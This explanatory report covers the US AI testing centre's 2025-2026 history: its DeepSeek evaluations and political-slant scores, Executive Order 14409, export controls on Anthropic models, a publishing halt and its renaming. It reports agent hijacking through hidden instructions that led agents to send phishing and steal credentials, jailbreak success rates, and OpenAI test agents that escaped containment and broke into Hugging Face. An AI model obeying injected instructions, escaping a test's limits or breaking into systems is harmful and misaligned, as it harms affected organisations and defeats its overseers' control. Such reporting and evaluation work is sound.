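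CAISI published its first results on 30 September 2025. It had compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. It used 19 benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks, some public and others built privately with universities and federal agencies. Thirteen measured performance. The political part had 190 questions on Chinese history and politics, according to iHLS's *Study Flags Security Gaps and CCP Alignment in Chinese DeepSeek AI Models*.

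The table gives some of the results. The political scores come from Ticong's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (2025).

| Test | DeepSeek | American models |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking exercises (Cybench) | 40% solved (V3.1) | 74% (GPT-5) |
| Repairs to real software (SWE-Bench Verified) | 55% solved (V3.1) | 67% (Opus 4) |
| Academic knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 89% correct (V3.1) | 90% (Opus 4) |
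| Openly malicious requests with a common jailbreak, a trick for getting past refusals | 94% answered (R1-0528) | 8% |
| Misleading CCP narratives, questions in English | 5% (V3.1) | 2–3% |
| Misleading CCP narratives, questions in Chinese | 12% (V3.1) | 2–3% |

CAISI also tested "agent hijacking", in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads while working for someone else. Agents built on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times more likely than American frontier models to follow these instructions. In a simulated workplace, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malicious software and stole login details. GPT-5-mini also cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek for similar work.

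Most of this is ordinary security and performance testing. The exception is the political measure, in which each question comes with a list of CCP talking points and a model's score is the average percentage of them that its answers agree with. CAISI treated a high score as evidence of censorship and foreign influence, and warned that it might pose a risk to application developers, consumers and national security. Lutnick went further in the press release, calling reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted".

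### Was this bias under another name?

Academic researchers would readily call Chinese propaganda in a model's answers bias. *Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment) in DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which compares DeepSeek-R1 with an OpenAI model, lists such propaganda as a form of bias alongside gender and left-right ideology. It also used much the same method as CAISI, asking equivalent questions in different languages and comparing the answers.

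But CAISI's test measures only whether a model repeats a government's claims. A model that repeats no Chinese talking points could still discriminate, for example by advising poorer teenagers against becoming diplomats.

CAISI's work on censorship came closest to a test for discrimination when it compared languages. In a second evaluation, published in December 2025, CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, agreed with about 26% of CCP talking points when asked in Chinese and 7% when asked in English. The effect was minimal in Spanish and Arabic. An auditor of societal harms would describe the gap as worse service for Chinese speakers, but CAISI reported it as censorship. Its staff evidently know how to change one feature of a prompt and measure how the answers shift, so their mandate, rather than a lack of technique, keeps them from testing for discrimination.

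There is also a reasonable case for treating political slant as a security matter, but it doesn't explain why a government should test for slant and not for other biases. CNAS (2026), a Washington national security think tank, argues that the spread of Chinese models embeds CCP ideology in foreign systems even when nobody in Beijing acts. Other developers can download these models and build on them. According to the Swedish Psychological Defence Agency's *Guided Intelligence*, Alibaba's Qwen family was the base for 39% of the adapted models created on the sharing site Hugging Face in the first half of 2025. A slant in one model might therefore reappear in thousands of products whose users don't know where it came from. A racial or sexual stereotype in a popular American model might spread in the same way.

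### Criticism of the test

The software developer Eric Hartford, who makes uncensored models himself and has an interest in the matter, called the whole evaluation a "political hit piece". He wrongly claimed that CAISI had not compared DeepSeek with other open models, when it had included gpt-oss. His better points, in *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, are that CAISI did not test American models for American bias and that outsiders cannot check private benchmarks.

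CAISI did put its Chinese questions to American models, which mostly passed, but it published no matching set of questions about claims that suit the American government. Such a test is feasible. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes one with 100 questions on sensitive Chinese topics and another 100 on American politics. DeepSeek-R1's answers differed clearly from those of the comparison models on the Chinese questions and hardly at all on the American ones. This supports CAISI's finding, but the comparison models were mostly Western, and a different set might have given different results. The same limitation applies to CAISI's test.

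Keeping test questions secret helps when a test measures skill, because a developer can't train a model on questions it has never seen. When CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro the following spring, partly on private tasks, it judged the model to be about eight months behind the American frontier, while DeepSeek's own figures had indicated a gap of about two months. For political questions, though, a reader needs to see the question, the answer and the list of talking points to decide whether the answer is "misleading" or merely a view common in China.

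Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) repeated CAISI's finding that DeepSeek gave four times as many inaccurate and misleading answers as American models on politically sensitive questions, but most of that difference came from answers in Chinese, which fewer American customers would read. In English, V3.1's score was 5%, which is low and only about twice that of the American models.

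In other ways the test may have understated the problem. CAISI's questions were about China, but CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* found that some Chinese models recited Beijing's positions when asked about human rights or ethnic minorities in unrelated countries. Kimi did so in about a third of answers on politically sensitive topics and DeepSeek in about a quarter. A score based on repeated talking points may also miss refusals to discuss a subject.

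*'Multi-part case study on China's media' finds that AI models can't hallucinate* (Osmonbekov, 2026) described two studies that complicate the contrast between Chinese and American models. One, published in *Nature*, asked American models the same political questions in Chinese and English. Raters found the Chinese-language answer more favourable to China's leaders and institutions 88.2% of the time for Claude Opus and 84% for GPT-4o. The researchers traced part of the effect to state media in training data. They took a Meta model whose training data contained almost none and trained it further on 6,400 state-scripted news items. It then gave a more Beijing-friendly answer than the original model nearly 80% of the time.

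The other study came from Meta's Oversight Board, which tested ten commercial models from six companies, one of them Chinese. On average, the models refused 34% of requests for political criticism involving countries with restrictive speech laws and 14% of those involving freer countries. Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for a protest flyer about Xi Jinping and wrote all five about Trump.

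These results don't contradict CAISI's low scores for American models, because a model can be more flattering in Chinese than in English without repeating an official falsehood. But they suggest that a model's nationality is a poor guide to whether it will be politically slanted. Neither study found that Beijing had deliberately manipulated the American companies.

### The measure disappears from the 2026 evaluations

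CAISI's next three published evaluations of Chinese models contain no score for censorship or CCP narratives. The May 2026 report on DeepSeek V4 Pro covers cyber skills, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), published in July, adds tests of how well the model resists hijacking and how readily it answers dangerous questions about biology and hacking. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published later that month, covers only cyberattacks.

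The slant had not gone away. *InfoOps Bench* (2026), a test of whether models will help with information operations, compared how often they complied with requests to write about harmless political claims and about claims critical of China that appear in mainstream Western reporting. DeepSeek V4 Pro's compliance was 55 percentage points lower for the claims critical of China. The smaller V4 Flash's compliance fell from 96% to 18%, the largest drop among the 19 models. For ten models the drop was less than 10 points, and Claude Opus 5 complied more often when the claims were critical of China.

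CAISI gave no reason for leaving the measure out. Chinese models had become much better at hacking by then, which made other tests more urgent, and the Kimi K3 evaluation was a hurried joint project with a British institute that had been ordered to avoid bias and free speech. Congress was still interested, and in November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned that the behaviour of Chinese models could differ "in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect". The political test was a much less settled part of the centre's work than its hacking tests, which appear in all five evaluations.

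### Should the institutes have kept bias?

The best argument for narrowing is that governments should do the tests nobody else can. Tests for weapons may need classified knowledge and special access to the model, and few people have the training to run them. A university can study stereotypes with an ordinary subscription. The *Nature* and Oversight Board studies, for example, both found something important without a government's help.

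But the *Nature* researchers, working from outside, could not repeat their training experiment on OpenAI's or Anthropic's models because the companies keep their training processes largely private. They had to compare the models' answers instead. Outsiders also usually get access to a model only after its release, when any fault has already reached the public. A bias team would rarely take scarce staff from other safety work, since virologists and social scientists are rarely candidates for the same job, and UK AISI's career experiment needed no security clearance. The two kinds of work do compete for money, computing power and managers' attention, so scarcity is a better argument for a small bias team than for none.

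Supporters of narrowing also argue that an institute that tests for weapons can appeal to both parties, while one that decides what counts as bias will make enemies whenever the government changes. The hostility to the American institute in 2024 and 2025 partly supports this. But dropping one contested kind of bias did not keep CAISI out of political disputes. It had given up fairness by the time of the DeepSeek evaluation, yet its director's superiors still had it score political opinions, and the Commerce Secretary used the report to advertise American products.

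Finally, discrimination is already illegal, and bodies other than the safety institutes enforce the law. A bank that uses a model to reject loan applicants unfairly answers to its regulators and the courts, whichever company built the model. This argument is strong where regulators are active and can see the system. It is weaker when thousands of businesses use the same model, because each regulator sees only the cases in its own field and nobody examines the model itself.

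Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies how data and AI affect society, raised this problem when Kyle renamed UK AISI. He was alarmed that the government had cut bias from UK AISI's scope, because ministers had promised to deal with such harms through it and had not made clear who would do so instead. UK AISI had published only two experiments on bias and was already turning to other subjects, so defenders of the change can argue that little existing work was lost, but that doesn't answer Birtwistle's question about who would take over.

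Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer, and Sarah Myers West made a broader objection in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), written for the AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the AI industry. Engineers of nuclear plants and aircraft work to risk thresholds, which set how much risk a society is willing to bear from a technology and took decades of public argument to establish. Khlaaf and West argue that AI companies and "AI safety" organisations have replaced these thresholds with vaguer standards of their own, and have used talk of an arms race to justify putting unreliable models into military service.

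If they are right, a shift to national security affects the standards for AI systems as well as the list of subjects. Officials who fear falling behind China may accept error rates that a hospital or benefits office would not, and those rates can then become normal elsewhere. Officials would accept that systems wrongly flag some people in exchange for speed.

One answer to Khlaaf and West's argument is that neither institute sets thresholds, since developers decide what to release. Khlaaf and West also blame the older "AI safety" movement, so bringing back the old name would not satisfy them. Their argument still partly applies to the institutes, because tests determine what evidence ministers have. A minister who receives detailed figures on hacking and none on discrimination will find it easier to act on hacking.

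The case for specialising is convincing for weapons and cyberattacks. It justifies leaving bias out altogether only if some other body has the job, the staff and access to the models, and neither government arranged that.

### Who tests for discrimination now?

In both countries, developers do most of the testing for bias. Anthropic, for example, has published results from a standard set of questions that checks whether a model relies on stereotypes when it lacks information. It also reported a score of 94% on its own test of political even-handedness, according to Osmonbekov. The companies choose these tests and decide what to publish. Academics and groups such as the Oversight Board check some models after release.

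In Britain, Kyle left bias to other parts of his department, but none of them appears to test frontier models routinely. The Equality and Human Rights Commission enforces discrimination law, and the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) regulates the use of personal data. In 2024 the ICO audited companies that sell AI recruitment tools and found that some let employers filter out candidates with certain protected characteristics. These audits were close to the work UK AISI gave up, but they covered finished products for one industry, and the ICO has no standing arrangement to examine unreleased frontier models.

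American law now offers less protection against bias. In April 2025 Trump told federal agencies to give low priority to "disparate impact" cases, in which a rule harms one group more than another without anyone intending it. Bias in AI models usually takes this form, since few developers set out to discriminate. Some state and local rules remain. Since 2023, New York City has required employers to get a yearly independent audit of automated hiring tools, comparing how often the tools select people of different sexes and races. The audit covers the hiring tool but not the general-purpose model it may be built on.

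At NIST, the word "bias" still appears in the title of the consortium's task group on the limitations of generative AI. ANSI abbreviates that title to BENGAL, which is also the name of a programme at IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services. The IARPA programme studies how flaws in language models could mislead intelligence analysts.

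## What happened to the American centre when AI became a security problem in 2026?

In 2025 Howard Lutnick gave the American centre a mandate built around national security, and its defenders had argued for it on much the same grounds. In 2026 a model appeared that threatened computer networks, and agencies with a much longer history of security work wanted to run the tests. By November 2026 the centre had lost two directors, and President Trump had left it out of his main order on testing AI. The centre kept testing models throughout this period, but White House officials had stopped its public reports on model reviews, and some of the centre's officials were reporting informally to the White House.

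### Mythos and a director who lasted four days

Anthropic announced in April 2026 that its model Claude Mythos Preview could exploit flaws in major operating systems and applications without human help. It had given the model to 50 organisations so that they could find and repair flaws in their own software first, according to *US to Evaluate Upcoming Models*. The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself* reports that the model found more than 10,000 "zero-day" flaws, which the software's makers did not yet know about. A list of such flaws is as useful to attackers as to defenders until the makers have written patches and users have installed them, so it mattered who had access. When Anthropic planned to give access to another 70 organisations, the White House objected, citing national security and doubts about whether the company had enough computing power.

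Anthropic and the government were already in dispute. In March the company had tried to stop the military from using its models for surveillance and autonomous weapons. Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War (the administration's title for the defence secretary), declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk to national security". The National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects the government's secret networks, was nevertheless using Mythos Preview (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, Daily Signal).

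The quarrel soon affected CAISI's leadership. In April the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, who had worked at OpenAI and most recently at Anthropic, to lead the centre, but he was out within days. Accounts of his departure differ. A Commerce official told Mitchell that the department had "decided to move in a different direction" while Burns was still completing the formalities of joining. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reported that the White House removed him four days into the job, partly out of antipathy towards Anthropic. According to MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*, the Washington Post reported that Burns lost the job after the White House realised where he had worked.

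Commerce's version gives no reason for the change, so it is compatible with the others. The Post's explanation fits the timing best, though it suggests that the White House had not looked closely at Burns before he started, since his career was public knowledge. Two years earlier, NIST staff had reportedly objected to Paul Christiano because of his ties to effective altruism. He was still the centre's head of AI safety in July 2026, according to Transformer, so the White House had not set out to remove everyone connected with worries about loss of control.

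Burns's replacement, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term. He took over while other officials were discussing whether the centre should lead the government's testing.

### The security agencies make their case

In the last week of April, the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cyber security, met technology companies and trade groups to discuss Mythos and similar models. Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) reported that the office was discussing a plan for the Pentagon to lead safety tests of models before federal, state and local governments used them. Lawfare reported that the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, also proposed a centre for evaluating new models under the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the spy agencies. Neither plan put the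 Commerce Department in charge.

CAISI argued for its own role on 5 May, when it announced agreements to test models from Google, Microsoft and xAI before and after release. In Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026), Fall argued that "independent, rigorous measurement science" was essential to understanding frontier AI and its implications for national security. He was presenting measurement, NIST's traditional strength, as something the security agencies needed.

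The announcement soon disappeared from the department's website. A person familiar with the matter told Axios that CAISI had been told to take it down while the White House worked out its AI order, and the television station KQ2 also reported that the instruction came from the White House. The agreements seem to have survived, since a month later CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* still listed Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI among the developers that had agreed to let the centre test their models.

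An earlier draft of the order would have given CAISI a formal mandate and required developers of the most powerful models to report to the government, according to The Next Web. Silicon Valley's allies in the administration lobbied against it, saying that it repeated Biden's approach. The White House then invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to a signing ceremony on 21 May, but it fell through after a few last-minute calls. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), in *AI Governance by Phone Call*, pointed out that the order already disclaimed any compulsory power. CAISI therefore faced opposition that spring both from officials who wanted the tests in a security agency and from others who didn't want a formal testing regime anywhere.

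### Order 14409, step by step

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. The text of the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* does not contain the word "safety". Much of it concerns defence against hackers. It directs the Treasury, for example, to set up a clearinghouse with the AI industry to find software flaws, check them and coordinate repairs. The part on testing models works as follows:

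1. The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian networks, create a classified process for measuring models' "advanced cyber capabilities". They had 60 days to do it.
2. They decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director makes this determination after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, CISA's director and other officials from the Department of War.
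3. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is still building qualifies.
4. If the model qualifies, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other "trusted partners".
5. The developer and the government choose those partners together, with the aim of strengthening the cyber security of critical infrastructure such as power and water.

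Developers can decline to take part, and the order rules out any compulsory licence for new models. The 30 days run before a model's release to the trusted partners, who might then have it to themselves indefinitely. Just Security pointed this out to correct several news reports that had described the period as a review before public sale. A company that joined the scheme could thus voluntarily give officials a say in who gets its best model and for how long.

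The three lead agencies must consult the Commerce Secretary, through NIST's director, when they design the benchmark and the voluntary scheme. NIST is not among those the NSA's director consults on covered models, and the order never mentions CAISI. "CAISI's absence is hard to ignore," Ilona Cohen, a former Obama administration lawyer, told Axios's *AI+ Government* newsletter (2026). She thought people would ask whether the government was reducing the centre's role or only redefining it.

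The milder reading had some basis, since CSIS saw the order mostly as extending to more agencies what companies were already doing with CAISI, and doubted that it would change much in practice. But if the work was the same, the government had no obvious need to give it to another group. Some officials complained that the order assigned a new group to do what CAISI was already doing, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which relied on a Wall Street Journal report.

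The security agencies' claim rested on a change in what people thought the tests were for. NIST has more than a century of experience with measurement, which is useful for testing how reliably a model performs a task. But the NSA knows far more about how cyberattacks succeed, which matters more when officials want to know whether a model could break into a power company. The NSA may also know which flaws foreign spies are already using, and it can compare a model's work with that of its own hackers.

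CAISI's mandate also made it easy to pass over. Lutnick had put the centre in charge of "unclassified evaluations", but the order made the new benchmark classified, so CAISI could not have led that work unless its duties changed. According to Axios, a separate national security directive issued around the same time gave the military and intelligence agencies until October to organise joint tests with frontier AI companies and develop standard testing methods.

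In 2025 the centre's defenders used the language of national security to present it as useful to Trump. A year later the same language favoured bigger agencies. Even if the centre had kept "safety" in its name, the NSA's expertise would have been just as relevant to Mythos, and the centre would have had fewer allies, because Republicans disliked the name.

The order leaves a large part of testing to others. The benchmark covers only cyber skills, while CAISI's duties also include biological and chemical weapons. The order also does not provide for tests of whether a model acts against its operators' intentions.

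### The June export controls

Ten days after signing an order that ruled out compulsory licences, the administration used a different legal power to force two newly released Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, off the market. Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and sells access to its models, had found a jailbreak and told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. On 12 June Lutnick ordered Anthropic to suspend exports of both models and keep foreign nationals from using them, according to Global Government Forum's *US forces Anthropic to shut down latest AI models* (2026). The administration said it feared that Chinese or Russian intelligence services might get hold of them.

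Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, realised that the company would have to take the models offline altogether and telephoned Lutnick that night. Lutnick told him that this was the goal, according to an anonymous US official quoted in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026). Anthropic sent engineers to Washington to show that it had dealt with the problem. CAISI and the NSA judged the changes inadequate, the company made more, and the models returned on 1 July. Cyber security experts wrote to the administration that other leading models had the same weakness.

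If this account is right, CAISI still mattered in June, because its technical judgement helped determine what Anthropic had to fix. Transformer called the centre only "peripherally involved", and reported that it had apparently tested the model days before the shutdown, with little effect on the decision. The two accounts may describe different stages. Lutnick, Bessent, the White House chief of staff and others argued over whether to block the models and when to let them back, while CAISI and the NSA examined the repairs. A small testing body would normally examine repairs, but its influence then depends on whether senior officials want its findings when they decide whether to block a model and when to let it back.

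The episode also gave Commerce a power over Anthropic that nobody had offered the old AI Safety Institute, though the centre itself gained no new authority. The legal basis was control of exports to foreigners, so the power depended on treating the model as a national security problem.

Fall resigned on 20 July, after three months. A Commerce official told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that the appointment had always been temporary. In April, though, a department spokesman had announced him to the Daily Signal as "the next Director", with no mention of a time limit. Arvind Raman, who had become NIST's director on 30 June, took over as acting head of the centre. Commerce expected to name a permanent director within weeks but had not done so by 8 November.

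### What did the publishing halt cover?

The Wall Street Journal reported on 9 June that administration officials, including Cairncross, had told CAISI to stop publishing reports of its model reviews. Gizmodo's account of the story described this as a pause while the agencies implemented Order 14409, and said the centre would continue to test models and share results inside the government.

NIST's website still shows a good deal of work from after June, and outside partners have published more. Later accounts made the halt sound broader than this. In November the Associated Press wrote that the centre "has stopped publishing its research", in a story that ABC News also ran as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

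| Published after the June instruction | Publisher | Date | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessment of GLM-5.2 | CAISI | 17 July | Chinese model |
| Cyber assessment of Kimi K3 | UK AISI and CAISI | 23 July, updated 12 August | Chinese model |
| TEVV-Athlon, a draft framework for evaluating AI systems | NIST | 7 August | Testing methods |
| Post on GLM-5.3 | The American centre | After the model's release on 14 August | Chinese model |
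| DualChem | Scale AI, in partnership with CAISSI | 28 October | Test of chemistry risks |
| Practices for incident readiness and response | CAISSI | After the September name change | Guidance for developers and testers |
| Draft practices for measuring uplift | CAISSI | After the September name change; comments due by 22 February 2027 | Testing methods |

The pattern suggests that the halt did not cover guidance, methods or, after mid-July at the latest, Chinese models. NIST's list has no report on how a new American model performed. The Associated Press story may also have been more accurate when it was published, since some of the guidance could have come out afterwards.

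Officials may have exempted Chinese models from the start, or they may have applied the halt to everything and then relaxed it. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) is consistent with both possibilities. Z.ai released the model on 16 June, CAISI finished its tests on 8 July, and the report appeared nine days later. CAISI could hardly have published the report much sooner, so its date is almost no evidence of what the rule was in June.

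Officials may have wanted to protect information about individual American companies' newest models. The GLM-5.2 assessment compared the Chinese model with GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.6, American models that had been out for months. The Kimi K3 assessment described the strongest American models mostly as an unnamed group. In the simulated company network, they reached 28.5 of the 32 steps on average, while Kimi K3 reached 17. In another set of 41 tasks, the best models gained the ability to run any program on the target in 20 cases on average, and Kimi K3 never did. Readers could see how far ahead American companies were without learning much about any one company's newest model. This is consistent with a rule against reports on American models, although no official has published such a rule.

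The halt may have prevented future reports on American models more than it interrupted an existing series. NIST's list contains no separate evaluation of an American model after the joint tests with Britain in late 2024. All of CAISI's published evaluations before June 2026 were of Chinese models, with American ones included for comparison. The agreements of May 2026 could have led to public reports on models from Google, Microsoft and xAI, but the instruction to halt came a month later.

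Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, objected on 26 June in a letter to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He sent Lutnick a copy, although the centre belonged to Lutnick's department. Budd asked them to let CAISI's research be published "to the extent possible". He argued that open results help other researchers improve their tests, and that CAISI's reports on DeepSeek had helped American businesses avoid insecure Chinese models. He supported the NSA's involvement and wanted it to work with CAISI.

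Budd also read Order 14409 as letting the NSA's director decide when to share assessments with developers and researchers, but the text is less clear. One sentence requires the agencies to set the threshold for covered models, "sharing such assessments with AI developers and researchers as appropriate", and the next gives "such a determination" to the NSA's director. The most natural reading is that the director decides on the threshold, or on which models meet it. Either way, the sentence concerns a classified cyber benchmark. Officials told CAISI to stop publishing its own unclassified work, but nothing in the order requires that.

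Some test results on frontier models still reached the public after the halt. Scale AI, a company that builds tests and training data, developed DualChem with the centre after the government asked it to work on chemistry. The test has 600 questions about chemistry that could be used for good or harm. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reported that Scale had tried it on about 30 frontier models. The best model answered about 67% of the questions correctly, and models usually answered even when they had recognised that a question might be dangerous. Scale could therefore publish safety findings from its work with the centre while the centre published none about individual American models under its own name.

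Congress asked more questions about the missing reports in August. By then the agencies had finished the voluntary testing framework that Order 14409 called for, which should have removed the stated reason for the pause. But the framework was still secret on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that in early November the Office of the National Cyber Director refused to give key documents about the framework to the Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit that had sued for them and reached an agreement with the government in September.

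### An escape that was also a break-in

In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. METR, an independent evaluator, investigated the incident in August. OpenAI had lost control of its agents, which went beyond a test that was supposed to contain them, while Hugging Face's defenders had to handle a security breach much as they would an attack by a criminal gang.

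The incident is hard to fit into Order 14409. The NSA's benchmark measures what a model could do to a network. Officials would have learned from a high score that such agents could break into a company, but not whether the agents would try without being instructed to. Learning that requires a test of a model's tendencies, which UK AISI attempted with its simulated exercises.

The order's section on crime has a similar gap. It directs the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting "anyone who utilizes AI" to get into a computer illegally, including people who employ AI agents. This assumes that a person intended the break-in. If the agents' operator intended only a test, prosecutors would have to decide whether anyone had committed a crime, and carelessness is usually harder to prosecute than theft.

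The government also responded differently to runaway agents than to the jailbreak a month earlier. In June it restricted Anthropic's models within a few days because foreign spies might use them. In September, after several reports of AI systems escaping their makers' control, Trump asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact, and by November the administration had not said how it would check that they complied, according to ABC News. Officials already had the power to keep an American product from foreigners, but that power is little help against a model that escapes during its developer's tests.

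Later in the year, the centre issued guidance on incident readiness that covers the training and evaluation of models, the stage at which the Hugging Face break-in happened.

### From artificial to super intelligence

The centre's third name came mainly from Trump's dislike of the word "artificial" and had little to do with security. At the launch of his AI Action Plan in July 2025, he said he couldn't stand the word. He tried out "supreme intelligence" that December and opened an online poll of alternatives on 19 September 2026. Three days later he told the United Nations that American documents would use "Super Intelligence" from then on, according to the timeline in *Does the Trump Administration's Campaign to Rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence' Matter?* (Hendrix, 2026). The State Department told American diplomats to change their documents to match.

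The executive order of 29 September extended this to the rest of the executive branch. Officials "will not acknowledge" the older terms, as far as the law permits. The stated reason is that the new words better capture the technology's "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities". In November, Markwayne Mullin, the Secretary of Homeland Security, corrected a reporter who asked whether AI might have caused a nationwide halt to flights. "We call it 'SI' around here, remember," he said, perhaps jokingly.

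The Center for AI Standards and Innovation became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The new name put innovation before standards and kept most of the old abbreviation, though the "AI" in CAISSI now stands for "Advancing Innovation". Researchers had used "superintelligence" for machines far more capable than people, such as the one in Bostrom's paperclip story, but the new name applied the term to every chatbot on sale. A reader might reasonably assume that the centre's guidance on "Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation", which covers today's systems, is about future machines.

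The list of duties on NIST's page repeats the 2025 list almost word for word. It still uses the name "Department of Defense", although Trump's orders call it the Department of War. The centre's evaluations are still unclassified, and the page mentions neither the NSA's benchmark nor the voluntary framework. A reader comparing the 2025 and 2026 lists would conclude that almost nothing about the centre had changed except its name.

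### Who does the centre answer to?

The centre formally answers to NIST's director and, through him, to the Commerce Secretary, but the White House helped manage it for much of the year. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which summarised a report in The Information, said that in about April Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the centre. The source was a senior Commerce official. The invitation would explain why Budd sent his June letter to them.

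According to the same 12 October report, the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. Earlier that month Trump had announced a "Super Intelligence Force", as CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* reported, and had put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge of coordinating AI policy. In May Cairncross had wanted a testing centre under Clayton's office, but by October the American centre had not moved there.

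By 8 November the arrangement was at least partly in place. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The former officials did not say which office, and the White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. It is unclear from the story whether the three officials had formally moved.

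The Associated Press called the centre "an independent division" of the Commerce Department, which overstates its independence. Lutnick could rename it and rewrite its duties with a press release, and no law protected its director. But NIST's reputation for measurement had kept the centre's findings at some distance from politics. Critics feared that the White House might now change or suppress results to suit technology companies. Others thought that staff with closer access to the president would have more influence and perhaps more money. Neither group could point to a result that the White House had altered, but outsiders would have had trouble detecting one because they had no reports on American models to read.

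Kratsios, one of the people managing the centre in 2026, had argued in July 2025 that industries should run their own tests. If he still believed this, he doubted that a large part of the centre's work belonged at NIST.

### Anthropic, rivalry or secrecy?

Hostility to Anthropic best explains the removal of Burns. It may also have made the June controls harsher, since experts believed that other companies' models had the same weakness. It doesn't explain the deletion of an announcement about Google, Microsoft and xAI, or a halt to reviews of every company's models. The hostility also faded, but the White House still drew the centre closer. By late August a federal court had ruled against the "supply chain risk" label, and Trump had told Axios that he no longer considered the company a threat, according to KQ2.

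Rivalry among officials explains more. Cairncross proposed moving evaluations to the intelligence agencies, helped order the halt on publishing, gained a say in managing the centre and was due to receive some of its senior staff. Order 14409 gave his office, the Treasury and the NSA roles that an earlier draft had apparently assigned to CAISI. Much of the AI industry wanted CAISI to remain its main contact in government, and OpenAI had called for a stronger centre days before the halt. However, most of what is known about this rivalry comes from anonymous officials involved in it. Lutnick himself seems to have invited Cairncross in, and officials who wanted less regulation had their own reasons to keep a formal mandate for CAISI out of the order.

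There were also good reasons for secrecy. Publishing that a model can break into a certain kind of network helps attackers choose which model to steal or jailbreak, and details of the test could show them how. Thousands of the flaws Mythos had found might still have been unpatched in June. It would have been reasonable to pause for a few weeks while agencies agreed on what was safe to publish.

This case gets weaker the longer the silence lasts and the more it covers. The White House also withheld the rules of a voluntary testing framework, which don't reveal software flaws. Yet the centre could publish the cyber skills of Chinese models that anyone can download and run, which is arguably more useful to a criminal than a score for an American model behind safeguards. Britain's institute, UK AISI, works with the country's cyber intelligence specialists and still published its results. Two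 weeks after OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, it reported how often the model had taken over a well-defended network, how long it needed and what each attempt cost. NIST's list of the American centre's work includes no comparable report.

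## What did other countries and the international network do with the word?

Most governments that set up institutes after Britain and the United States also chose the word "safety", and they kept it when those two countries dropped it. Australia announced its AI Safety Institute in November 2025, nine months after the British renaming and five months after the American one. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) count ten other countries with bodies like Britain's, often set up with British help, in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*.

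The table compares the main ones. Their founders meant quite different things by similar names.

| Body | Founded | What its founders wanted it to cover | Name by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan AI Safety Institute | February 2024 | Evaluation methods and standards, with fairness, privacy and security as parts of safety | No known change |
| EU AI Office | 2024 | Rules protecting health, safety and fundamental rights | Never contained "safety" |
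| Singapore AI Safety Institute | May 2024 | Testing, safe design, checks on AI-generated content, governance | Unchanged |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute | November 2024 | Risks from advanced AI and from its malicious use | Unchanged |
| Korea AI Safety Institute | November 2024 | Technical limitations, misuse, loss of control | Unchanged |
| IndiaAI Safety Institute | January 2025 | Safety, security, inclusion and trust | Unchanged |
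| INESIA (France) | January 2025 | National security risks, support for regulators, reliability | Unchanged |
| Australian AI Safety Institute | Announced November 2025 | New capabilities, risks and harms | No known change |

### South Korea put the word in a law

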